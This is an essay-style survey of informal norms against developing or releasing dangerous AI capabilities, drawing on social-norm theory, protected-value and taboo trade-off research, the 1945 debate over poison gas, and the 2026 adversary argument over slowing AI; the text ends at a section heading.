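# Informal norms against building or releasing dangerous AI, and what happens when they conflict with other duties

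## What counts as an informal norm against a dangerous AI capability

An informal norm is a shared rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches, rather than because a law or court enforces it. Some informal norms in artificial intelligence concern capabilities that seem too dangerous to build or release. They apply mainly to developers, the companies and other bodies that train advanced AI models. In 2019, OpenAI held back a text generator for fear of misuse, though no law required it to. In September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The United States and China, which produce the strongest models, did not sign.

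Restraint means not developing, or not releasing, a capability despite being able to. Whether it survives a conflict with another serious duty, such as defending a country, depends first on the reason for it. A company may withhold a model because it expects disapproval, because the model costs too much to run, or because scarcity raises its price. The pressures that would lead the company to release the model are quite different in each case.

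### Bicchieri's definition

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential definition of a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule for a type of situation is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to such situations, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs. They must believe that enough other people follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough people think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). These beliefs are enough for some people, but others comply only if they also think that the people who hold that one ought to follow the rule might punish a breach or reward compliance.

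A person's preference for following the rule has to depend on believing that others follow it and expect people to follow it. If the person would still want to comply after losing either belief, something other than a social norm explains the conduct.

Bicchieri limits social norms to "mixed-motive" situations, in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma. In her version two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A player who cares only about these payoffs defects whatever the other does. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks the same four outcomes differently:

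| Outcome for the player | Payoff | Rank if only payoffs matter | Rank for a norm follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| Player defects alone | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| Both defect | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Player cooperates alone | 0 | 4th | 4th |

With the ranking in the last column, each player does best by matching the other's choice. The dilemma has become a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect of each other. If "cooperate" means holding back a dangerous capability and "defect" means building it, two developers who share a norm can both hold back for as long as each expects the other to. If they stop expecting this, both will build, even though their preferences haven't changed.

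A norm can therefore exist while nobody obeys it. Enough people may be willing to comply under the right conditions but not believe that those conditions hold. People also differ in how many others must comply before they will, so after a few visible breaches some may no longer feel bound by the rule while others still do.

Compliance with a prohibition is also hard to detect, because it consists of not doing something. Bicchieri points out that we cannot tell whether a prohibition explains the absence of some conduct without finding out what people believe and expect. If no developer has released a certain kind of model, the reason may be a norm, or nobody may know how to build such a model yet.

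### What a norm is not

Habits such as brushing one's teeth fail Bicchieri's test because people keep them whether or not they expect others to. A moral rule can fail it too, since a person may refuse to do something however everyone else behaves. A business strategy does depend on conditions, but commercial ones. Norms and business strategies can be hard to tell apart in practice. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, Mint observed that the company also stood to gain from the model's fearsome reputation.

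A company policy is a written rule that one organisation sets for itself. Many developers now publish safety frameworks built on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as "if-then commitments", under which the company will take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level of capability. A company can rewrite its own policy, but nobody can rewrite a norm that way, because a norm consists of many people's expectations of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that there is no simple way to change a norm on purpose. A policy may still express a norm, or help to start one, if companies come to expect the same of each other.

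Courts can enforce contracts and laws, while the penalties for breaking a norm are informal. Bicchieri's examples range from gossip to open censure and ostracism. In 2019 OpenAI drew up a legal agreement for sharing its unreleased model with research partners, and any partner who signed it was bound by contract, whatever the rest of the field expected. Laws also bind people who never agreed to them. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) explains that norms can become laws, but only when someone codifies them.

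A taboo is an extreme form of informal norm, so strong that people refuse even to weigh the benefits of breaking it. Schneider, in *A case for AI taboos*, argues that taboos forbid much more than the danger itself because people overrate their own judgement. For instance, some religious traditions that condemn idolatry forbid statues whether or not anyone worships them. Schneider adds that a taboo stops working if people can break it without consequences. The taboos Schneider proposes concern everyday manners, such as not passing on a chatbot's raw output or giving it a human name. Developers' rules about dangerous capabilities are not taboos in this sense, because developers weigh the benefits in public. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), for example, Anthropic considered the good that self-building AI could do in science and healthcare alongside the risk of humans losing control of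 it.

### Building and releasing

Some norms forbid developing a capability, while others forbid only releasing it. Four capabilities come up most often. Cyberattack capability is the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Help with biological weapons means guidance that would bring someone closer to making and spreading a pathogen or toxin. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Recursive self-improvement is developers' term for AI that builds its own successor without people.

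Norms against releasing a dangerous capability are easier to keep than norms against developing one, because everyone can see a release, while development happens in private. Bicchieri notes that when people can hide what they do, they can publicly support a norm while often breaking it in private. She suspects that such a norm decays quickly once people learn how common the violations are. Writing about states and military AI, Sweijs and Romansky say that norms spread more easily when outsiders can verify compliance, which military secrecy makes harder.

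A norm against release still allows the capability to exist, and a single breach may be irreversible. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on these "open-weight" models, stresses that publication gives permanent access to the model's capabilities.

### How staged release began

The norm about release can be traced to 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue any passage of text in a plausible style. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI also withheld the training data and code. Until then, AI researchers had normally released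 everything at once, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020). OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and wrote that the field would eventually have to settle its publication norms.

In May OpenAI turned withholding into a procedure, which it called staged release. It would publish a family of models from small to large, and use the time between stages to study what people did with them. It released the version with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. At each stage OpenAI considered, among other things, how soon others would be able to copy the model anyway.

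For some months other laboratories also withheld their larger models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, built a chatbot on GPT-2 and chose not to release the large version. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of GROVER, their own text generator, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small variant of its model. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. "Coordination is difficult, but possible", it concluded. In Bicchieri's terms, each of these decisions gave the next laboratory some reason to expect others to comply.

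That expectation did not last, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still went through with its last stage, to give later developers a complete test case. It reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The episode is decent evidence that one company's policy can spread to its peers within months, but much weaker evidence that the restraint prevented harm.

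Restraint had drawbacks even at this scale. Staged release delayed some benefits. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* gives the example of a doctor at Imperial College London who, once the model was out, adapted it in 24 hours to write accurate scientific abstracts. Independent researchers also found it harder to evaluate a model they could not fully obtain. The new attitude was not spread evenly through the field. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, asked whether institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of work before publishing it. Support was higher among those who knew about AI safety and gave it priority.

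### Three candidates

International-relations scholars describe a life cycle for norms, which Sweijs and Romansky summarise. Advocates first frame and promote a rule. If a critical number of important actors accept it, others follow in a cascade, and in time people internalise it. Together with Bicchieri's two expectations, this life cycle helps to sort AI rules into established norms, emerging norms and proposals. A norm is established when the people who would have to obey it hold both expectations. It is emerging when disapproval of breaches is spreading faster than confidence that others will comply. A proposal has advocates but little wider support so far.

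The rule that came out of GPT-2, that a developer should withhold a model until safeguards against its misuse are ready, is an established norm among the leading American companies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's policy requires stronger evaluation, safeguards and security as a model crosses each capability threshold, and OpenAI supported a similar structure before the US Senate in 2023. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered their early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. But a norm under Bicchieri's definition belongs to a particular population, and here that population is small. Mint judged in April 2026 that OpenAI and Google had sensible release policies, while laboratories that publish their weights, especially Chinese ones, tended to care less about safety. Among those laboratories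 the norm is at most emerging. In February 2026 *Beyond the Binary* was still arguing that they should defer a release wherever they cannot make access safe.

The second candidate is that developers should not let AI build its successor unaided. This norm is still emerging and rests almost entirely on disapproval. In September 2026, a leaders' declaration published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), demanded human control. The Straits Times noted in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that the declaration did not call outright for a slowdown. Campaigners went further. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, Brakel (2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies*. Three days after the declaration,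 three other organisations also urged limits in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) openly censured a single company, which is the kind of informal sanction that Bicchieri has in mind.

Expectations of compliance are much weaker. The heads of the main American laboratories called for a slowdown in September 2026, but Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. Companies also disagree about what the rule covers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any AI contribution to improving a model as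 recursive self-improvement, while others count only a process with no people in it. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a given task from a general instruction while people supervised. Companies have been breaking the rule for years under the broad definition, and although they all comply under the narrow one, their compliance means little while no model can yet do the whole job.

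The third candidate is the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text and defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports developing it. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 names. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell,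 described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

This statement proposes a prohibition, which would most naturally take the form of law. Its supporters made lifting the prohibition depend on safety and public consent, and did not mention what rival developers do. In a US poll released with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But that figure measures what people personally believe. For a norm to exist, developers must believe that others expect restraint of them, and must see their rivals showing it. The statement may have helped persuade developers that others expect restraint, but it could do little to make their rivals show it.

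### Competing obligations

A competing obligation is a duty that seems to require what a norm forbids. It differs from ordinary temptation because other people may expect a developer to fulfil it just as firmly as they expect restraint, so the developer faces disapproval either way. Bicchieri's account implies that what people do then depends largely on how they classify the situation, because cues in the setting determine which of several applicable norms comes to mind.

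The strongest of these duties is to defend one's country or an ally. Developers already take part in that work. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. The duty to equip defenders, who may need a dangerous tool to guard against it, is nearly as strong. OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing the full GPT-2, which would help others detect text the model had written. It conceded that releasing its detector would also help adversaries evade detection.

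Some duties are unrelated to adversaries. Patients may be waiting for treatments that a more capable model would help to find. Companies have duties to their investors, and Martin points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars when their chiefs called for a slowdown, and that AI stocks fell that week. Companies also have duties to their employees, whose jobs may depend on keeping up with competitors that do not hold back.

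## How a taboo loses its force when it conflicts with another duty

A developer can break a norm to meet a competing obligation without weakening the norm. The breach may fall under an exception that everyone already accepts. It may be an override, a single departure by people who still hold the norm. Or it may be part of the norm's erosion, a lasting loss of its force. American policy on poison gas in the Second World War includes examples of an accepted exception and an override, and the bombing of cities in the same war is an example of erosion.

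### Exceptions, overrides and erosion

Someone who acts within an exception to a norm has not broken it, because the people who hold the norm agree that it does not apply in those circumstances. In June 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first. No law obliged him to make this promise. American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985) explains that the United States had signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas, but the Senate had never ratified it. The rule that bound Roosevelt was therefore an informal norm, and retaliation was a recognised exception to it.

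People who override a norm think another duty outweighs it in that case, but they still expect the norm to bind them afterward. They usually feel they owe others an explanation. If their peers accept the explanation, the override may later become an exception, because the next person in a similar position can cite it.

When a norm erodes, people stop feeling that they have to explain why they broke it. In the summer of 1944, Winston Churchill reminded his advisers that people had regarded the bombing of open cities as forbidden in the previous war, but now everybody did it "as a matter of course". The historian Barton Bernstein (2015) describes the same change in the United States, where the rule against killing noncombatants had once seemed deeply embedded in the informal code of war. By May 1945 the Allies had firebombed Dresden, killing about 35,000 to 45,000 people, and the Americans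 had firebombed Tokyo, killing about 80,000.

A norm can also erode while everyone still complies with it. The United States never used lethal gas in the Pacific, but public opposition to using it weakened as casualties mounted. In polls reported by the National WWII Museum, the share of Americans who disapproved of using gas against the Japanese fell from 75% in September 1944 to 65% in March 1945 and 54% in June. These polls measured personal opinions, which are not quite the same as the expectations that make up a norm in Bicchieri's sense. Still, a president who broke the norm in June 1945 would have faced much less disapproval than one who broke it nine months earlier.

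So nobody can tell from a single breach which of the three has happened. That requires looking at what people do afterwards, especially whether they still condemn the next breach.

### Protected values

Psychologists have studied why people refuse to break some rules no matter what they would gain, and when they stop refusing. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, calls a value "protected" if its holder will not trade it for anything, however small the sacrifice or large the benefit. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca proposed that such values are absolute rules about actions rather than about their consequences. For example, someone who holds a protected value for forests will refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase would not affect any trees.

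Two features of protected values matter when obligations compete. People apply these values more strictly to what they do than to what they allow to happen, so a person may refuse to destroy one forest even to save several others. People are also more willing to violate these values to prevent a loss than to make a gain. Some who would never destroy a forest for economic gain would destroy it to prevent an economic loss, though the same result can often be described as either a gain or a prevented loss.

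*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven small experiments testing how absolute these values are. The fifth made protected values conflict with each other. Fifty-two people answering an online questionnaire imagined that they were President of the United States, negotiating with other politicians over cuts to ten government programmes, including famine relief in Africa, cancer surgery for the poor, the protection of endangered species and the enforcement of laws against sweatshops. Participants first said whether each cut would be acceptable if it saved enough money. Then they saw 20 pairs of programmes, in which either both values were protected or neither was, and said what they would do if they had to choose.

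Only 32 participants had enough values of both kinds for a comparison. Their answers were as follows:

| Response to a pair of programmes | Both values protected | Neither value protected |
|---|---|---|
| Would give one programme priority | 53% | 57% |
| Would cut some of both | 35% | 45% |
| Morally wrong to cut one to spare the other | 34% | 15% |
| Morally wrong whichever one is cut | 7% | 0% |
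| Such choices can always be avoided | 23% | 12% |

Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". Their participants who had refused to trade a value for money were mostly willing to trade it for another protected value, and they settled such conflicts much as they settled ordinary ones. In 66% of the cases with two protected values, they did not think it immoral to sacrifice either.

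In about a third of cases, participants still thought it would be wrong to sacrifice one of the two values, more than twice the rate for ordinary values. They were also about twice as likely to deny that the conflict had to arise as they were when the values were ordinary ones. Someone who holds a norm firmly may respond to a competing duty by insisting that there must be a way to honour both.

The experiment probably makes protected values look weaker than they are. Its definition was loose enough to include people who could imagine acceptable cuts but thought such cuts never occur in reality. Participants also had nothing at stake in their answers. Baron and Leshner warned that their results do not help predict behavior, since people often act against values they sincerely hold.

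Another of their experiments suggests that people hold protected values partly because they have not thought about what might justify breaking them. They asked 63 people to judge eight kinds of harm, and had some of them imagine a benefit great enough to justify the harm. Among participants who did this for half of the items, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on those items, and stayed at 46% to 47% on the rest. When people with a protected value did think of a justification, it was usually more of the same thing, such as sacrificing some lives to save more lives. Earlier questions in the study may have prompted that answer, but it fits the pattern that people give up a protected value more readily for something of the same standing.

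### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock offers an explanation for this pattern. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, start from the idea that a community treats certain values as sacred, meaning infinitely important, and regards it as wrong even to compare them with ordinary goods. Someone who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars has already shown that they are not much of a friend. What happens when a person weighs two values then depends on whether they are sacred:

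- In a routine trade-off, a person gives up one ordinary thing for another, as when paying someone to clean a house.
- In a taboo trade-off, a person gives up something sacred for something ordinary, as when selling a vote.
- In a tragic trade-off, a person has to give up one sacred thing to save another.

Taboo trade-offs provoke outrage, and Tetlock and colleagues predicted that the longer a person spent considering one, the more outrage they would provoke, because even considering it is an offence. A tragic trade-off should have the opposite effect, because both options involve a sacred value and long thought shows respect for what is at stake.

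They tested this on 228 people, who read about Robert, a hospital director deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and on higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, the hospital had one liver, and an equally sick six-year-old needed it too. Robert decided either quickly and easily or after much time and thought, and he either saved Johnny or did not. Each participant read one of the eight resulting stories and rated the decision. The researchers combined the ratings into an index of outrage from 1 to 7:

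| What Robert did | Johnny's life against money | Johnny's life against another child's |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| Did not save Johnny | 5.41 | 3.81 |
| Decided quickly and easily | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| Decided after long thought | 4.48 | 3.18 |

When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny and money, participants' outrage depended heavily on what he chose. They judged him most harshly (5.71) for choosing the money after long thought and least harshly (1.51) for choosing Johnny at once. They also thought worse of him if he hesitated before choosing Johnny. When the alternative was another child, his choice hardly mattered, and participants cared more about how he had reached it.

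The same figures show that people still disapprove when a trade-off is tragic. They are less angry at someone who sacrifices the sacred value, and angrier at someone who protects it, because protecting it now also harms someone.

A sacred value loses its force when it conflicts with another. Usually a person who keeps to the rule does nothing wrong, and can refuse an offer without considering its size. Once a second sacred value is at stake, refusing also means failing someone. Since neither option is innocent, comparing them stops being shameful, and the person begins to ask how much is at stake on each side, which is what a taboo forbids. The person may still decide to keep the rule, but will do so because of a calculation that new facts could reverse.

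The hospital experiment tests only part of this sequence. A child's life was at stake on both sides of the tragic choice, so both options involved the same value, and Robert broke no rule by giving the liver to either boy. Participants also judged someone else's decision rather than making their own. The programme cuts in Baron and Leshner's study come closer to a conflict between different values, but none of them violated a norm as strong as a weapons taboo.

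Groups also differ in what they hold sacred. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from campus political organisations about buying and selling things such as votes, human organs and the right to a jury trial. Average outrage was 4.48, against 2.68 for routine purchases, but the libertarians were barely annoyed. Tetlock (2003) also reported in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when somebody redescribes it as a routine or tragic one.

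### Marshall's proposal to use gas

In *Unthinkable and Tragic* (2013), the political scientist Thomas Dolan applied this psychology to war. He objected that discussions of weapons taboos had overlooked the possibility that norms conflict with each other. A leader may find a forbidden weapon unthinkable when its only advantage is convenience. But if not using it means breaking another serious obligation, such as the duty to protect one's own soldiers, the taboo may no longer restrain that leader. Dolan claims only that this can happen. A summary published by his university, the University of Central Florida, makes the stronger claim that emotional resistance to the weapon does not exist in such cases. The experiments support the more cautious claim, since much of people's resistance remained.

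Dolan's example is General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff. Dolan says Marshall accepted the taboo on gas, but after heavy American losses on Iwo Jima in February and March 1945, he wanted to use it on Okinawa before the troops landed. Marshall later said that gas would have driven the inhabitants to a remote part of the island and kept the Japanese soldiers in gas masks for about a week, leaving them too weak to resist much. He said the Americans landed without using it mainly because the British objected, fearing that Germany would respond with gas in Europe. The battle killed nearly 12,500 Americans, and the invasion of Japan itself was planned next.

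On 29 May 1945, three weeks after Germany's defeat, Marshall raised the matter again with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and Stimson's assistant John McCloy. He proposed that the Army use gas only on the last pockets of resistance, away from civilians, and said it need not be the newest or most potent kind. His staff argued in a June paper that gas would save American lives and that the British no longer feared German retaliation. They conceded that using gas would erode moral restraints, but said this would make no practical difference because any future enemy would use chemical weapons against the United States on the first day anyway.

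Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, opposed the plan. He had told Roosevelt in 1944 that gas and germ warfare "would violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of". On 20 June he replied sharply to Marshall that Roosevelt had ruled out using gas first. American Heritage concludes that Marshall apparently never took his plan to Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, and the United States kept to the norm.

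People who break a taboo only because it conflicts with another duty have a reason to break it no more than that duty requires, because they still value what the taboo protects. Marshall was proposing this kind of override, and his limits on the type of gas and the targets fit it well. By contrast, General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use "any kind of gas" against Japan at once, which suggests that he did not feel bound by the norm.

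Baron and Leshner found that people sometimes accept a small risk of a harm they claim to rule out entirely, which would also make small breaches easier to defend. They asked people whether a regulator should approve a genetically engineered wheat that carried some risk, such as killing a few of those who ate it or driving a wild plant extinct. Some participants said they would not accept any chance of a given harm. Yet in 43% of those cases they approved the wheat if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. At a one-in-ten chance, they approved it in 7.5% of cases. If the values had been absolute, both figures would have been zero. Would-be violators may therefore prefer small breaches both because they still hold the norm themselves and because others will object less.

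Would-be violators also have to persuade people that the conflict is real. According to Dolan, a government's decision to break a taboo may depend on how far other decision-makers and the wider society see the conflict too. Marshall could not assume that they did. The Navy trusted in bombing and a blockade, and some Air Force generals thought that bombing alone might defeat Japan before any invasion. Anyone who thought the invasion unnecessary would see little reason to break the taboo, because the soldiers' lives would not depend on gas. Public opinion also mattered. Time magazine wrote during the war that military thinkers expected gas to save Allied lives, but that the decision was a matter of politics and public morals. Marshall's staff planned what they called a program of education to persuade Americans.

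### How well the case supports the theory

Dolan's theory fits the psychology, but it rests on a single case, and that case has other possible explanations. The most obvious is that Marshall was responding to the military balance. In December 1943, after more than 3,400 American casualties in four days at Tarawa, the head of the Army's Chemical Warfare Service argued that gas would save lives. His superiors refused mainly because Germany might have used gas against the coming landings in France. The duty to protect soldiers was as serious then as in 1945, but by May 1945 Germany was out of the war, and Japan had produced only 7,500 tons of chemical agents, compared with America's 135,000. But Marshall had wanted to use gas on Okinawa while Germany was still fighting, so the end of that threat cannot be the whole explanation.

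A second difficulty is that Marshall never called the choice tragic. At the May meeting he equated gas with phosphorus and flamethrowers, which the Army was already using, making the decision seem nearly routine. American Heritage notes that when he later recalled his plans for Okinawa, he never mentioned that gas was inhumane. He may have felt a conflict and kept it to himself, as generals often do, but he may also have stopped thinking of gas as special. In that case, his proposal would suggest that the taboo had eroded, rather than that he still held it and overrode it.

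Other remarks Marshall made that day give some support to Dolan's reading. According to Bernstein, Marshall urged Stimson and McCloy to use the atomic bomb on a purely military target, or at least to warn the inhabitants before attacking a manufacturing area. He feared that killing so many noncombatants would bring moral condemnation on the United States. So Marshall clearly recognised moral limits on weapons. But this evidence is indirect, since he could have wanted to spare noncombatants and still been willing to gas soldiers.

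The failure of the proposal is harder to interpret. Dolan can explain it by saying that Marshall's colleagues did not share his sense of conflict, and the records partly support this. Bernstein reports that Stimson and McCloy showed no interest in endorsing gas and seemed uneasy about it, although McCloy favoured reconsidering the policy if public pressure grew. But Dolan could have explained success just as easily, by saying that the colleagues did share Marshall's sense of conflict. To test the theory properly, one would have to measure how widely people perceived a conflict before knowing what they decided.

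Marshall may not have faced a full conflict of duties. He argued that gas would be useful but never that it was necessary, and the Army's invasion plans did not depend on it. If the Army could have won without gas, with acceptable losses, the duty to its soldiers did not strictly require breaking the taboo. In that case, his argument for gas rested on how many lives it would save.

Finally, the theory explains why people begin to weigh a taboo against another duty, but does not predict which they will choose. Leahy also knew that American soldiers were dying, and he still upheld the taboo. Baron's work gives a reason to expect others to do the same, because protected values restrain acts more strongly than omissions. Using gas is an act, while letting soldiers die for lack of it is an omission. Baron and Leshner asked, for example, how many children a vaccine could kill before people would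 refuse to use it to save 1,000 others. The typical answer to such questions is well below the number saved. People with more protected values across the eight items set lower limits on average, though the correlation was modest (−0.35). A duty to prevent harm therefore starts at a disadvantage against a norm that forbids causing it.

### One decision described in two ways

In an imaginary case that applies the theory to AI, a developer can train a model that its own researchers estimate might help an amateur make a pathogen. Safeguards are not ready, and no law forbids the training. Two executives give the board different reasons to train the model, though the model and its dangers are the same in both accounts. One says it would bring in a billion dollars before the company goes public. The other says that a hostile state is months away from a similar model, and that the country needs its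 own in time to prepare vaccines and defences.

If people regard restraint here as sacred, the first account describes a taboo trade-off. They can be expected to react with outrage if the company goes ahead and with approval if it refuses at once. They would probably think less of a board that spends weeks on the revenue forecasts before refusing than of one that never asked for them. The company would therefore have good reason to keep its deliberations private or to describe the decision differently.

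The second account describes a tragic trade-off. People should disapprove moderately of either choice, and think better of a board that visibly struggles with the decision. Some employees who would have refused to work on the model for the sake of revenue should become willing to work on it. Others will still think it wrong, and some will insist that the country could be defended without it. Executives who still hold the norm should try to keep the breach small, for example by training a single model, guarding its weights closely and giving access only to vaccine researchers. They should also spend much of their effort convincing others that the hostile state is that close. Anyone still unconvinced will see only the profit, and will respond as people do to a taboo trade-off.

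These predictions hold only for people who treat restraint as sacred. Developers already publicly weigh the benefits of dangerous capabilities, so many of them would see the first account as describing an ordinary business decision with a drawback for safety, much as the libertarian students saw nothing outrageous in a market for votes. Employees and members of the public may see it differently. The theory also does not predict what the board would decide in the second account, just as it could not have predicted whether Marshall or Leahy would prevail.

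The second account also has an advantage unrelated to sacred values. It describes preventing a loss rather than making a gain, and people compromise protected values more readily to avoid losses. Two more accounts would separate the effects. In one, the developer trains the model to avoid bankruptcy, which is an ordinary loss. In the other, it trains the model to cure a disease, which sets lives against the norm without any enemy or threat to the country. If people accept the bankruptcy account as readily as the survival one, that would count against Dolan's explanation. If they accept the cure account but reject the bankruptcy one, that would support it. Researchers could test this with a survey that varies the accounts, as others have done for nuclear and chemical weapons.

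Both executives may be telling the truth, because a model that a country needs for its defence can also be very profitable. This makes it tempting to use the adversary argument insincerely, claiming that a dangerous capability must be built because an adversary will otherwise have it first or alone. The argument can weaken people's resistance whether or not the adversary is close, so the fact that it persuades an audience is not evidence that it is sound. How far the company breaks the norm is a better clue to its motives. If it trains the model for national survival and then sells access a month later, it has gone well beyond what that duty required.

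## Whether a duty to defend against adversaries justifies building dangerous AI

In September 2026 American officials used the adversary argument to reject proposals for slowing AI down. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. A government must protect its people, and a company may have to act on its behalf.
2. An adversary will build the dangerous capability.
3. If the adversary has it first, or alone, the harm will be grave.
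4. Building the capability ourselves will prevent that harm.
5. No less dangerous means would prevent it.
6. The harm prevented outweighs the danger that building adds.

If all six claims are true, the developer should build the capability even though a norm forbids it. In public, people who make the argument mostly defend the claims about what the adversary will do and how bad that would be, and say much less about the others.

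### The argument in September 2026

On 8 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told a Breitbart News event that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He suggested that America's huge defence budget would not protect the country. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that a week later he told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this".

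President Donald Trump made the same case on 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump accepted there could be guardrails, but wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". He also thought winning would help to deal with the risks.

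Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller version of this argument in 2024. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, that China could still build it first, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also argued that a healthy American lead would make superintelligence safer, because the United States could use part of the lead for safety work at the most dangerous moment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. On this view, if the United States held back, China would create the danger anyway and the free world would lack a defence against it.

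Some of Trump's allies do not seem to hold this view. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told the laboratories that they should slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* presents this as hostility to Amodei, and it was. But if a laboratory may slow down whenever it likes, it can hardly have a duty to its country to build the models it decides against.

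Chinese officials objected mainly to the measures aimed at China. Amodei had called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" and wanted to keep the most advanced chips out of Chinese hands. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". A senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. None of them rejected the idea of a slowdown or offered one.

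Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, took a position closer to Bessent's, but from China's side. He said China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and was pursuing AI leadership for that reason. When either country makes this argument, it gives the other a reason to believe that its adversary will build dangerous AI.

### What the duty to protect covers

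Almost everyone accepts that governments must protect their people, but that duty covers every serious danger, including the danger from AI that a government builds to defend them. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, because it would strip every state of its sovereignty.

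Browne is writing about superintelligence, and his point is much weaker for capabilities that people can control. A model that can find flaws in software and does only what its operators ask benefits its owner. The adversary argument is therefore stronger for cyberattack tools than for recursive self-improvement.

A company has no duty of national defence except through its government. AI companies and governments already have close ties. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) mention military awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also note that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power, so a rival may react to a company's lead as if the government held it. But these ties do not entitle a company to decide what risks the public should run. A developer that cites national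 defence to justify building a capability its government has not asked for still has to explain why it was entitled to make that decision.

### Whether the adversary would build it anyway

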